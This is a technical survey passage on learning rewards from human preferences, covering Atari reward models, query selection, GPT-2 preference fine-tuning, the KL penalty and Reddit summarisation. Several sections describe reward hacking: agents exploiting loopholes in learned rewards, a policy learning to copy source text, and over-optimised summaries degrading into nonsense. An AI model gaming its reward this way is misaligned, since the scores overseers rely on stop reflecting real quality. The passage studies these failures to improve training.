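The 2018 reward models learned from clips spanning entire successful runs, whereas the frozen reward model in 2017 learned only from early play, which included little good behaviour. A lack of good behaviour in the clips therefore can't explain the 2018 failures. The clips didn't show the new agent, which found behaviour that the model overrated, and no one compared clips of that behaviour with other clips.

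Random clip selection is a decent defence against reward hacking as long as annotators keep comparing new clips. If an agent spends half its time exploiting a loophole, about three quarters of new pairs will include at least one clip of it. Even a tie helps when the reward model predicts a high reward for one clip and a low reward for the other, because training then pulls the two predictions together. In some of these runs, especially those with noisy labels, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

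They trace part of the problem to timing. The learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so the model predicted roughly when a reward was due but not the exact moment. An agent can exploit that by lingering near the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe two such cases from the Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and occasionally jumped and missed. They don't specify whether these agents had frozen reward models.

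McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same kind of failure on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They collected a fixed number of comparisons while training the first agent, and varied the total length of that training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training produced a better first agent but a worse reward model for training new ones. The clips from the 8-million-step runs were concentrated in high-reward behaviour, while those from the 1-million-step runs covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. The researchers suspect that the reward model from longer training overfitted to good behaviour and so gave poor guidance to new agents, which start out behaving badly.

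This is only an indirect warning for systems that start from demonstrations, because cloning also shifts the clips towards good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues didn't use demonstrations, and they saw no such trend in environments small enough to list every state. When they averaged five reward models in one of those environments, every new agent did at least as well as the original, whereas single models gave erratic results. The ensemble that Ibarz and colleagues dropped as a way of choosing clips might therefore have helped with loopholes.

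A frozen reward can still work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results when new policies were trained on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repairs.

### Reward pits

Programmed answers follow the game score, but human annotators introduced a different kind of error by rewarding things that the game doesn't. The annotators were contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning and worked from the same kind of instructions as in 2017.

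In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model could then reward the agent for dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The annotators also made the error of favoring clips that appeared to show exploration. Ibarz and colleagues had reason to hope that this preference would help in games that are hard to explore, but in Montezuma's Revenge it created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent. BeamRider was the only game in which human answers led to better results than programmed ones, probably because the annotators' hints happened to be good.

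Work by Marklund and colleagues may help explain why rewarding progress helped in Enduro in 2017 but trapped the agent here. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard reward model treats their choice as a judgment of what happened within the clip. It then rewards the agent for being in a promising position, and the agent may be able to collect that reward forever.

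Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives nothing and has only a small chance $\epsilon$ per step of moving on. The next state is an intermediate goal with a reward of −1, where the agent can either stay or continue. Continuing takes it to the real goal, which pays $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The average reward per step for always moving on is

$$\frac{\epsilon (M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

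With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, moving on earns about 0.97 per step, and staying at the intermediate goal earns −1. If the reward model wrongly gives the intermediate goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of the real goal's reward, moving on appears to earn 1.03 per step and staying appears to earn 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward then stays put and gets the worst possible result.

The agent gets stuck this way only if it can stay in a promising position and can't often collect the real reward. Both are true of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro, a driver who keeps gaining on the cars ahead will eventually pass them, so rewarding the approach does less harm.

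### Better clips or better exploration

Ibarz and colleagues ran no experiment that separates the benefit of better clips from the benefit of better exploration. The clips are samples of the agent's play, so a better starting policy improves both.

Some evidence suggests that demonstrations help the policy explore, and some that they give the reward model better clips to learn from. DQfD agents trained on the real score needed no comparisons, and demonstrations still raised their score in Montezuma's Revenge from almost nothing to over 4,600 points. Exploration must account for much of that gain. Adding automatic comparisons changed only the reward model's training data, since the policy already had the demonstrations, and scores still rose in three games. The training data therefore mattered too, but this gain came from adding labeled comparisons, so it doesn't show how much an annotator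 benefits from seeing better clips.

A cleaner test would train two agents side by side, one with demonstrations and one without, on a single reward model that learned only from clips of the agent with demonstrations. If the agent without demonstrations did well, the main obstacle would have been a lack of good clips for training the reward model. If it still never reached the first key, the obstacle would have been exploration. The frozen-model experiment comes close to this design, but freezing the reward model caused a separate problem.

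### Demonstrations as evidence about the reward

In robotics, demonstrations can improve the questions without giving the robot a starting policy. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and that only the weights $\omega$ are unknown. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and uses the demonstrations to update it, giving more probability to weights that would assign the person's behaviour a high reward.

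It then chooses which trajectories to show. An older method, volume removal, looks for pairs where each answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal solution under this rule, since nobody can predict which copy the person will choose. They replace it with information gain:

$$H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\bigr]$$

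The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$ to question $Q$, given its current belief $b$. The second is the person's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the possible weights. For two identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the answer gives no information. If half the plausible weights clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the terms are 1 and 0, and the answer gives one bit. The method therefore avoids asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In user studies on a driving simulator, a simulated tossing robot and a real robot arm, people found its questions easier than those chosen by volume removal.

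In simulation, a robot with one demonstration was as accurate after 10 answers as a robot without demonstrations was after 30 answers in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving an arm. In the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to provide, three demonstrations worked less well than one.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. In their simulations, though, adding the demonstration after the questions worked almost as well as starting with it. Leaving it out was much worse, especially when few questions had been asked. So most of the benefit came from the information the demonstration gave about the reward, and only a little from the better questions it made possible.

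Bıyık and colleagues' robot had only a handful of weights to learn, while the Atari reward model had to learn the relevant features from pixels. They say their method differs from the Atari one because data from people controlling physical robots is expensive. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses the same information-gain principle, and adds a model of which features a person pays attention to in each question.

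Recent results don't all support the decision to pick clips at random. In *LEMUR*, random choice recovered most of the achievable performance. But in *SPEAR* (2026), which trains a simulated robot to open a drawer, the robot succeeded only 14.0% of the time with random choice, compared with 69.7% when the system chose pairs that were easy to tell apart. The difference may come from the labeller. *SPEAR*'s simulated labeller, modelled on vision-language models, sometimes declines to answer, so an unclear pair can waste a question. By contrast, Ibarz and colleagues' program could always use the game score.

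Other researchers try to make the behaviour more varied. *SENIOR* (2025) separates this task from choosing questions. One part of the system selects clips with clearly different motions, and another directs exploration towards behaviour that people prefer. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) argue that a single policy is a poor source of questions even as it improves, because each version behaves much like the last. They asked five people which of two walking robots came closer to a reference video, judging only the height and tilt of the body. When the two robots were about equally close, the participants couldn't decide around 60% of the time.

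Kadokawa and colleagues therefore train a new policy from scratch after every update to the reward model, and compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. With a simulated annotator who could recognise only large differences, their method learned the target posture, while methods that compared clips from a single policy did not learn it within 2,000 questions. Starting from scratch is almost the opposite of cloning an expert. It works when a new policy can quickly learn to do something worth comparing, as it can with a simulated walking robot. It would suit Montezuma's Revenge less well, because new policies would mostly fail to reach the key.

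## GPT-2 in 2019: preference training with and without a supervised stage

Before preference training, a language model is pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so even its earliest answers are mostly fluent and nothing like random play. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 method to one such model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

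"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" covers four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, and annotators chose the most cheerful continuation for one task and the most vivid for the other. In the remaining two, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles. For the summaries, the researchers ran preference training both from the pretrained model and from a model that had first learned to imitate example summaries.

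### From joysticks to tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this writing as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token produces the next state, with no randomness. Each episode starts from a prompt in a dataset. The reward usually comes once, at the end. In the formal version in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns zero except the one that ends the answer.

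The Atari agents chose from 18 actions, while GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens. There are about $7 \times 10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length used for the book passages. Almost all of them are nonsense, so a policy that picked tokens at random would almost never write a sentence worth judging. Pretraining solves this problem. It is a form of behavioural cloning, although the people who wrote the text were not demonstrating the task the model would later perform.

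Exploration is also easier for a language model than for an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, which must follow a long route to the first key. The language model can reach any answer of the allowed length within one episode, and the reward model scores every answer it finishes. Annotators also have a basis for choosing, because even when all four continuations are dull, one is usually a little happier than the rest.

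But the policy still can't reinforce an answer that it never samples. Suppose a very good answer requires six independent choices, and the model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time, so it produces the whole answer one time in a million. If every correct choice raises the score a little, each one appears in a tenth of the samples and the model can learn them separately. If the score rises only when all six are correct, the first success takes about a million samples. Cheerfulness is close to the first case, and a maths problem marked right or wrong is closer to the second. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) identifies rewards that arrive only at the end as an obstacle to exploration in reasoning tasks.

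### Four answers and one choice

Ziegler and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their training process had four steps:

1. The starting model writes four answers to each prompt, and an annotator picks the best.
2. The reward model trains on these choices. It is a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs a score.
3. The policy, another copy of the starting model, writes two million answers and trains on their scores. The algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes better-than-expected answers more likely while limiting the size of each update.
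4. In some runs, annotators also compare answers from the changing policy, and the team periodically retrains the reward model on all the choices so far.

The starting policy therefore supplies all of the first comparisons, as it did in the Atari experiments.

The reward model predicts an annotator's choice with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_0$ to $y_3$, the predicted probability that the annotator picks answer $b$ is

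$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, it has a 48% probability of being chosen. Offering four answers makes better use of the time an annotator spends reading a long prompt. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but annotators' scores clustered around a few values and drifted as the policy changed.

For the book passages, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a dataset of books, before collecting comparisons. They call this supervised fine-tuning, but the books only gave the model more text of the right kind. Nobody had demonstrated the task by writing cheerful or vivid continuations for it to imitate.

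### The KL penalty

Trained on a sentiment score alone, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The scoring network, a classifier of Amazon reviews, assigned this a 99.97% probability of being positive. Its training on real reviews gave it no basis for judging incoherent text.

To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ is the fixed starting model, which serves as the reference policy, the policy trains on

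$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

An answer loses some of its reward if the policy has made it more likely than it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets how much. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats. The team adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vivid ones. At 10 nats, a typical answer is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

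The penalty does more than keep the output varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \rho(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many answers, and the sum is higher when the policy favours answers that are likely under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus without the sum and still got gibberish, so the sum kept the model writing English. The penalty was also part of how the task was defined, since annotators judged only the style of the continuations and the team relied on the penalty to keep them coherent and on topic.

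A bug that reversed the reward showed how well this worked, because training still pulled the model towards natural language. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent explicit text even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the bug only when training had finished.

### Where the penalty leads

For a given reward and $\beta$, one policy achieves the highest average penalised reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by maximising that average while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

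$$r(x, y) - \beta \left( \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} \right)$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Ziegler and colleagues print the exponent as $\beta$ times the reward, so $\beta$ has the opposite role there from the one in their penalty.)

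Suppose one answer scores 5 points above all the others and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponential multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference policy gave it a probability of one in a million, its weight becomes 0.022 against roughly 1 for all the other answers combined, so its final probability is about 2%. If the reference policy gave it one in a thousand, its weight becomes 22 and its final probability is about 96%. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the answer was under the reference policy.

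At the 2% optimum, the good answer has a penalty of about 4.99, which cancels nearly all of its advantage. Every answer then has the same penalised reward, about 0.01, so moving probability from one to another can't raise the average. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$, and halving it to 0.25 would raise the one-in-a-million answer's probability from 2% to 99.8%.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with a prior probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

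The penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. The optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference policy allows, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, this policy tends to concentrate on a few answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training with a small $\beta$ can narrow the output further, because a policy that can't match the optimum may get closest to it by repeating a few good answers.

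It is also unclear how much an explicit penalty protects against reward hacking. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites later evidence that, at the same distance from the reference policy, the penalty increases the reward model's score without improving the true reward. PPO already limits each update, so stopping training early often has much the same effect. Still, the penalty became standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it when describing current training, often with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

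### What two million samples can find

The formula describes where training would end if the policy could take account of every possible answer, but in practice the policy learns from samples. Suppose each prompt has one excellent answer, which the starting policy produces with a probability of one in a million. If the policy never changed, two million samples would include an average of two excellent answers, with a 14% chance of including none. If the probability were one in a thousand, the same number of samples would include about 2,000.

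Training can do better than this calculation suggests, because the policy changes as it learns. If smiles score well in one scene, the policy writes more smiles in others, and excellent answers become less rare. But the policy still needs some partial successes early on.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training fell short of the best possible policy on a version of the sentiment task where the review classifier supplied the reward. To estimate that policy, they drew many continuations from the starting model and reweighted them by reward. After two million training samples, a smaller GPT-2 still earned much less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, but more training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples, because the continuations it favors are too rare in the starting model's output.

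The team also deliberately made the starting model's output less varied. They lowered its temperature, which favours likelier tokens, to improve the quality of its text. At a temperature of 0.5, which they used for news, a token that was 1/50 as likely as another becomes 1/2,500 as likely. This probably gave annotators better answers to compare but made unusual ones harder to find.

### Cheerful and vivid continuations

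For the book passages, the starting policy was good enough for preference training. When the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, all between outputs of the starting model, annotators preferred it to the starting model on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Training on 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference. For cheerfulness, annotators also preferred the model trained on their choices on 77% of passages when it was compared with a model trained on the review classifier.

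The published samples show how simple the successful strategy was. In one scene, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model continued with ordinary dialogue, while the trained model's three continuations all had a smiling officer. The starting model probably produced such continuations often enough for a few thousand comparisons to identify them, and for the policy to find them without demonstrations.

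### Summaries with and without demonstrations

Summarisation was harder. The main models used 60,000 comparisons. The supervised models learned from the reference summaries in the two datasets, and these demonstrations varied in quality. For example, one Reddit user had summed up a long post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

The table compares the models on copying, ROUGE and accuracy. Copying is the percentage of summary sentences taken whole from the source, calculated from the sentence counts in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary, and the figures average three versions of it. For accuracy, the researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only claims the text supported.

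| Model | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained only | 4% | 8% | 10.6 | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Pretrained, then preferences | 71% | 98% | 11.2 | 28.7 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised only | 3% | 16% | 11.9 | 31.1 | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

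Preference training alone produced a model that mostly copied from the source text. When a supervised stage came first, the model usually wrote its own sentences, and its summaries had the highest ROUGE scores of the four. ROUGE measures resemblance to reference summaries, so it favours a model trained on them.

The copying model made fewer false claims, however, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually remains true. The supervised models paraphrased badly, swapping names or combining facts that didn't belong together. Preference training after the supervised stage barely improved accuracy. The gains of three summaries on Reddit and one on news are too small to mean much with only 30 texts each.

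Annotators also chose the copying model over the model with both stages for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, and over the supervised model for 97% and 80%. They even preferred it to the human reference summaries, for 96% and 84%.

The researchers also tested a baseline that outputs the first three sentences of the text. It needs no training, yet annotators preferred it to the copying model for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. Its average ROUGE score on news is almost equal to that of the model trained with both stages.

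The copying model was slightly more sophisticated than that rule, because it seldom copied the beginning of a text that opened with a greeting or a headline-like label. On Reddit, it started by copying the first three words for 28% of all posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The pretrained model had also avoided such openings, so the habit may have come from the starting policy rather than the reward model.

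### Why one model copied and the other didn't

Before preference training, the supervised model copied about as often as the pretrained one on Reddit (3% against 4%) and twice as often on news. These figures don't support the explanation that the supervised stage made copying rare and so left preference training little to amplify.

The optimal policy makes this more puzzling. The researchers scaled the rewards so that those for the starting model's answers had a standard deviation of 1, and they set $\beta$ to 0.03 on Reddit. If we treat each summary, very roughly, as either copied or not, a reward advantage for copying of only an eighth of a standard deviation would raise copying from 4% to 71% at the optimum. The same advantage and $\beta$ should have raised the supervised model's 3% to a similar level, but it ended at 6%.

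Average copying rates may hide part of the explanation, since the KL penalty applies to each prompt separately. The supervised model might have copied readily from a few posts and almost never from the rest, which would leave preference training few copied summaries to reinforce on most prompts. Supervised training could have this effect because it teaches the model to put its probability on one summary of each post. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found a related problem in continuous control. As the variance of the reference policy's actions shrank while their average stayed the same, the KL penalty grew until it slowed or stopped learning. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how copying varied between prompts, so this explanation remains a guess.

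The comparisons may also have differed, because in the team's method the starting model supplies the first answers that people judge. Most of the pretrained model's summaries were false, so for an annotator looking for accuracy, a copied summary would often have been the only safe choice. The supervised model's summaries of news were accurate about two thirds of the time, so copying would have had less of an advantage. On Reddit, though, the supervised model's accuracy was nearly as bad as the pretrained model's, so this explanation works better for news.

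Under the team's method, adding the supervised stage would change the starting policy, the reference policy, the network from which the reward model began and the answers in the comparisons all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The researchers also warn that results varied considerably between training runs and that repeating the runs with people was expensive. For 60% of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the model trained on 30,000 comparisons to the one trained on 60,000, a difference that is probably noise.

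### What the annotators were choosing

The instructions told annotators to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't tell them to avoid copying. The pretrained model's copied summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced copying. This explains how the copying started, but not why annotators preferred copied text to the reference summaries. OpenAI says the researchers disagreed, finding the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their explanation is that the annotators, freelancers hired through Scale AI, wanted to work quickly. Checking whether a summary copies the text is much faster than judging its quality.

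Measured agreement was low. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, where random choice would produce 25% agreement, two of the researchers agreed about 61% of the time, two annotators 46%, and a researcher and an annotator 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but the appendix, which has the full set of figures, gives it as the agreement between pairs of annotators.) The annotators agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which may mean they shared a shortcut, but the evidence is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points.

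Scale's quality checks could easily have missed annotators' shortcut of choosing copied summaries. Scale mixed test questions with known answers into the real work, but built the test questions from the starting model's output. As the policy learned to copy, the real questions became less like the test questions. An annotator could do well on the tests and still choose copied summaries in the real questions.

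The annotators' preference for the copying model is weak evidence that leaving out the supervised stage gives better summaries, because the same people supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. Their preference shows that the model learned what they rewarded. In the follow-up project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers and annotators agreed nearly as often as researchers agreed with each other.

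### Old comparisons and new ones

Ziegler and colleagues also tested how much it matters to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In one version, all the comparisons showed answers from the starting model, and the reward model stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. In the other, annotators kept judging new answers during training. They made three quarters of the comparisons scheduled for the training period in its first half, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Some of the new comparisons included two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy, so the reward model could learn directly from the contrast.

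Using new comparisons made little difference on the book passages. With 5,000 comparisons each, the two versions tied for cheerfulness, and the one with new comparisons won 52% to 48% for vividness. The task needed few comparisons, and the policy stayed close enough to the starting model for the old ones to remain useful.

For summaries, new comparisons seem to have mattered. In the paper's results table, annotators preferred the model trained with new comparisons for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the table's figures are safer to use because the paper describes the test behind them, with 1,024 texts per dataset and three annotators for each text. The 71% may have been taken by mistake from another result, the share of sentences the model copied on Reddit. New comparisons raised the average ROUGE score by 3.2 points on news but only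 0.1 on Reddit, and the researchers say even the larger gap could be mostly noise.

OpenAI says that relying on the starting model's answers "performed poorly" for summaries. It still gave higher ROUGE scores than no preference training, 11.1 against 10.6 on Reddit and 25.6 against 20.6 on news. But the researchers noticed that the summaries were often inaccurate, a problem that doesn't depend on the annotators' preference for copied text. With a $\beta$ of 0.03 or 0.1, the penalty was weak enough for the policy to move far from the answers the frozen reward model was trained on.

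Continuous collection also made annotators' mistakes harder to catch. Answers had to come back within about 30 minutes, and by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the team might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's choices. The team concluded that it should collect comparisons in large batches and check the data before training on it, and it used this approach for Reddit summaries the following year.

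## Reddit summaries in 2020: one supervised model in several roles

In 2019, annotators preferred summaries from a model that had skipped supervised training and learned to copy from the source text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters) and made the supervised stage central to the method.

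Their demonstrations came from TL;DR, a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The team filtered it to 123,169 posts and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The researchers trained on Reddit rather than news because simple copying does badly on Reddit posts but too well on news, where annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

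### What the supervised model did

The supervised model wrote the first summaries that annotators compared. The pretrained model could have written them, but it copies more from the post. About 67% of the word pairs in the 1.3B pretrained model's summaries also appear in the post in the same order, compared with 49% after supervised training. Supervised training also makes it more likely that both summaries in a comparison are competent, and the annotator's choice can then depend on finer points, such as which one covers more of the story.

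The policy also started as a copy of the supervised model, which already produced good summaries often enough that preference training needed little exploration to find them. Annotators gave 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's summaries a perfect overall score, and preference training raised this to 45%.

Results from best-of-N sampling support this reading. This method draws N summaries from the supervised model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the supervised model further. At the same average reward, annotators judged these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. A policy that started from the pretrained model would have had to learn the task from the reward alone.

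PPO needs a value function to predict how much reward a partly written summary will receive. Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks, so that early updates to the value function couldn't partly destroy what the starting policy had already learned. The policy received more reward with this change.

The reward model also started from a supervised model, which had already learned to relate posts to summaries. Of the supervised model's roles, this is probably the easiest to fill with a different model. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a policy with 410 million parameters and built its reward models from separate networks with 70 and 160 million.

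Finally, the supervised model served as the reference policy for the KL penalty. In the main runs, $\beta$ was 0.05, and the 1.3B policy finished 18 nats from the supervised model, so the average penalty was 0.9 points. That is substantial, because a summary that scores 0.9 points above another has a 71% predicted chance of winning the comparison.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty encourages the policy to explore instead of settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose depends on the reference policy resembling the models that wrote the summaries that annotators compared. If the pretrained model had been the reference, the penalty would have pulled the policy towards text that annotators had rarely or never judged.

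The team used a series of supervised models rather than a single one. The earliest comparisons used summaries from a 750-million-parameter version, and the final policies started from later, larger ones. The reference policy therefore only approximately matched the source of the compared summaries.

### From continuous collection to batches

Stiennon and colleagues replaced continuous collection with batches to bring annotators' judgements closer to the researchers' own. They sent annotators a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a new policy and prepared another batch.

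Collecting data in batches left time for quality control. About 80 contractors worked for an hourly wage, which removed the incentive to rush. They first trained on shared examples, and wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. Researchers discussed disagreements with them and dismissed the weakest performers. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

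The supervised model also helped check whether annotators' standards were drifting. Most batches included comparisons between its summaries and the human references. A change over time in annotators' preference between the two would have been a sign of drift, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

Because annotators gave feedback in batches, the reward model was not corrected while a policy trained. Each policy generated a million summaries for the frozen reward model to score, and annotators saw the results only afterwards, if at all.

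### Whose summaries people compared

The public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Each showed two summaries of one post, drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, the human references and various baselines. The team had no systematic plan for the mixture and "chose what seemed best at the time". The appendix lists the sources for each of the four successive reward models, and the table below groups those counts. (They add up to slightly fewer comparisons than the published total.)

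| Reward model | Comparisons | Only references and supervised models | At least one best-of-N summary, none from RL | At least one summary from RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10,790 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 80.9% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 62.8% | 14.5% | 22.7% |

All the summaries in the first set of comparisons, and most in the last, came from the supervised models or the people they imitated. Human references appeared in half of the comparisons for the first three reward models and in 44% for the fourth. A reference could lose these comparisons, unlike a demonstration in the automatic comparisons on Atari, so the reward model could learn what was wrong with the reference.

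Better policies also made the comparisons harder. Two annotators agreed 71% of the time on pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, but 60% on pairs from the model trained with feedback (standard error about six points). The 6.7B reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 70% to 62%. Starting from a model that already behaves well spares annotators from choosing between two useless answers, but the answers then differ less, and people disagree more about which is better.

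### Better than the demonstrations

Annotators preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time.

Length accounted for some of this advantage. Annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write close to the maximum length. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from the two models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then calculated the preference at equal length. For the 6.7B model, it fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

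Training on feedback didn't bring back copying either. The 6.7B feedback model's overlap with the post was 46%, slightly below the supervised model's 49%, although the 1.3B version's rose from 49% to 53%. These results can't be attributed to the supervised stage alone, because the team had also changed the annotators' training, the size of the models and the way it collected data.

The result also doesn't establish that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. Annotators spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the demonstrations were summaries Reddit users had already written, only 23% of which earned a perfect score. A fair test would be to pay people to write good summaries for the same number of hours and train a supervised model on them. The researchers considered this too expensive.

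### Pushing against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against their third reward model, using different values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$, to find out how far a policy can follow a reward model before the model's scores become useless. A weaker penalty let a policy move further from the supervised model. With $\beta$ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies finished 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away. The published samples from the far end of the experiment come from a policy at 250 nats. Annotators compared the policies' summaries with the human references, and the researchers compared the results with the reward model's predictions.

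Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell while predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

Over a 48-token summary, a distance of 19 nats means that a typical token in the policy's output is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. At 250 nats, it is about 180 times as likely. The policy at 250 nats began its summary of a post by a man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appears in its summary of a post about a landlord who wouldn't repair a fridge, and many of the summaries end by asking for help in the same misspelled words. They still convey the rough gist of the posts.

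The reward model's training data help explain the failure. Only 5.5% of its comparisons included a summary from reinforcement learning, and all of those summaries came from a policy 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The most heavily optimised samples in the data were best-of-63 summaries, at 3.2 nats. Nobody had compared a summary about stubborn postponing with a normal one, so the model had to extrapolate from much milder examples. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the best summaries in the experiment had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human references, so almost no references scored much higher.

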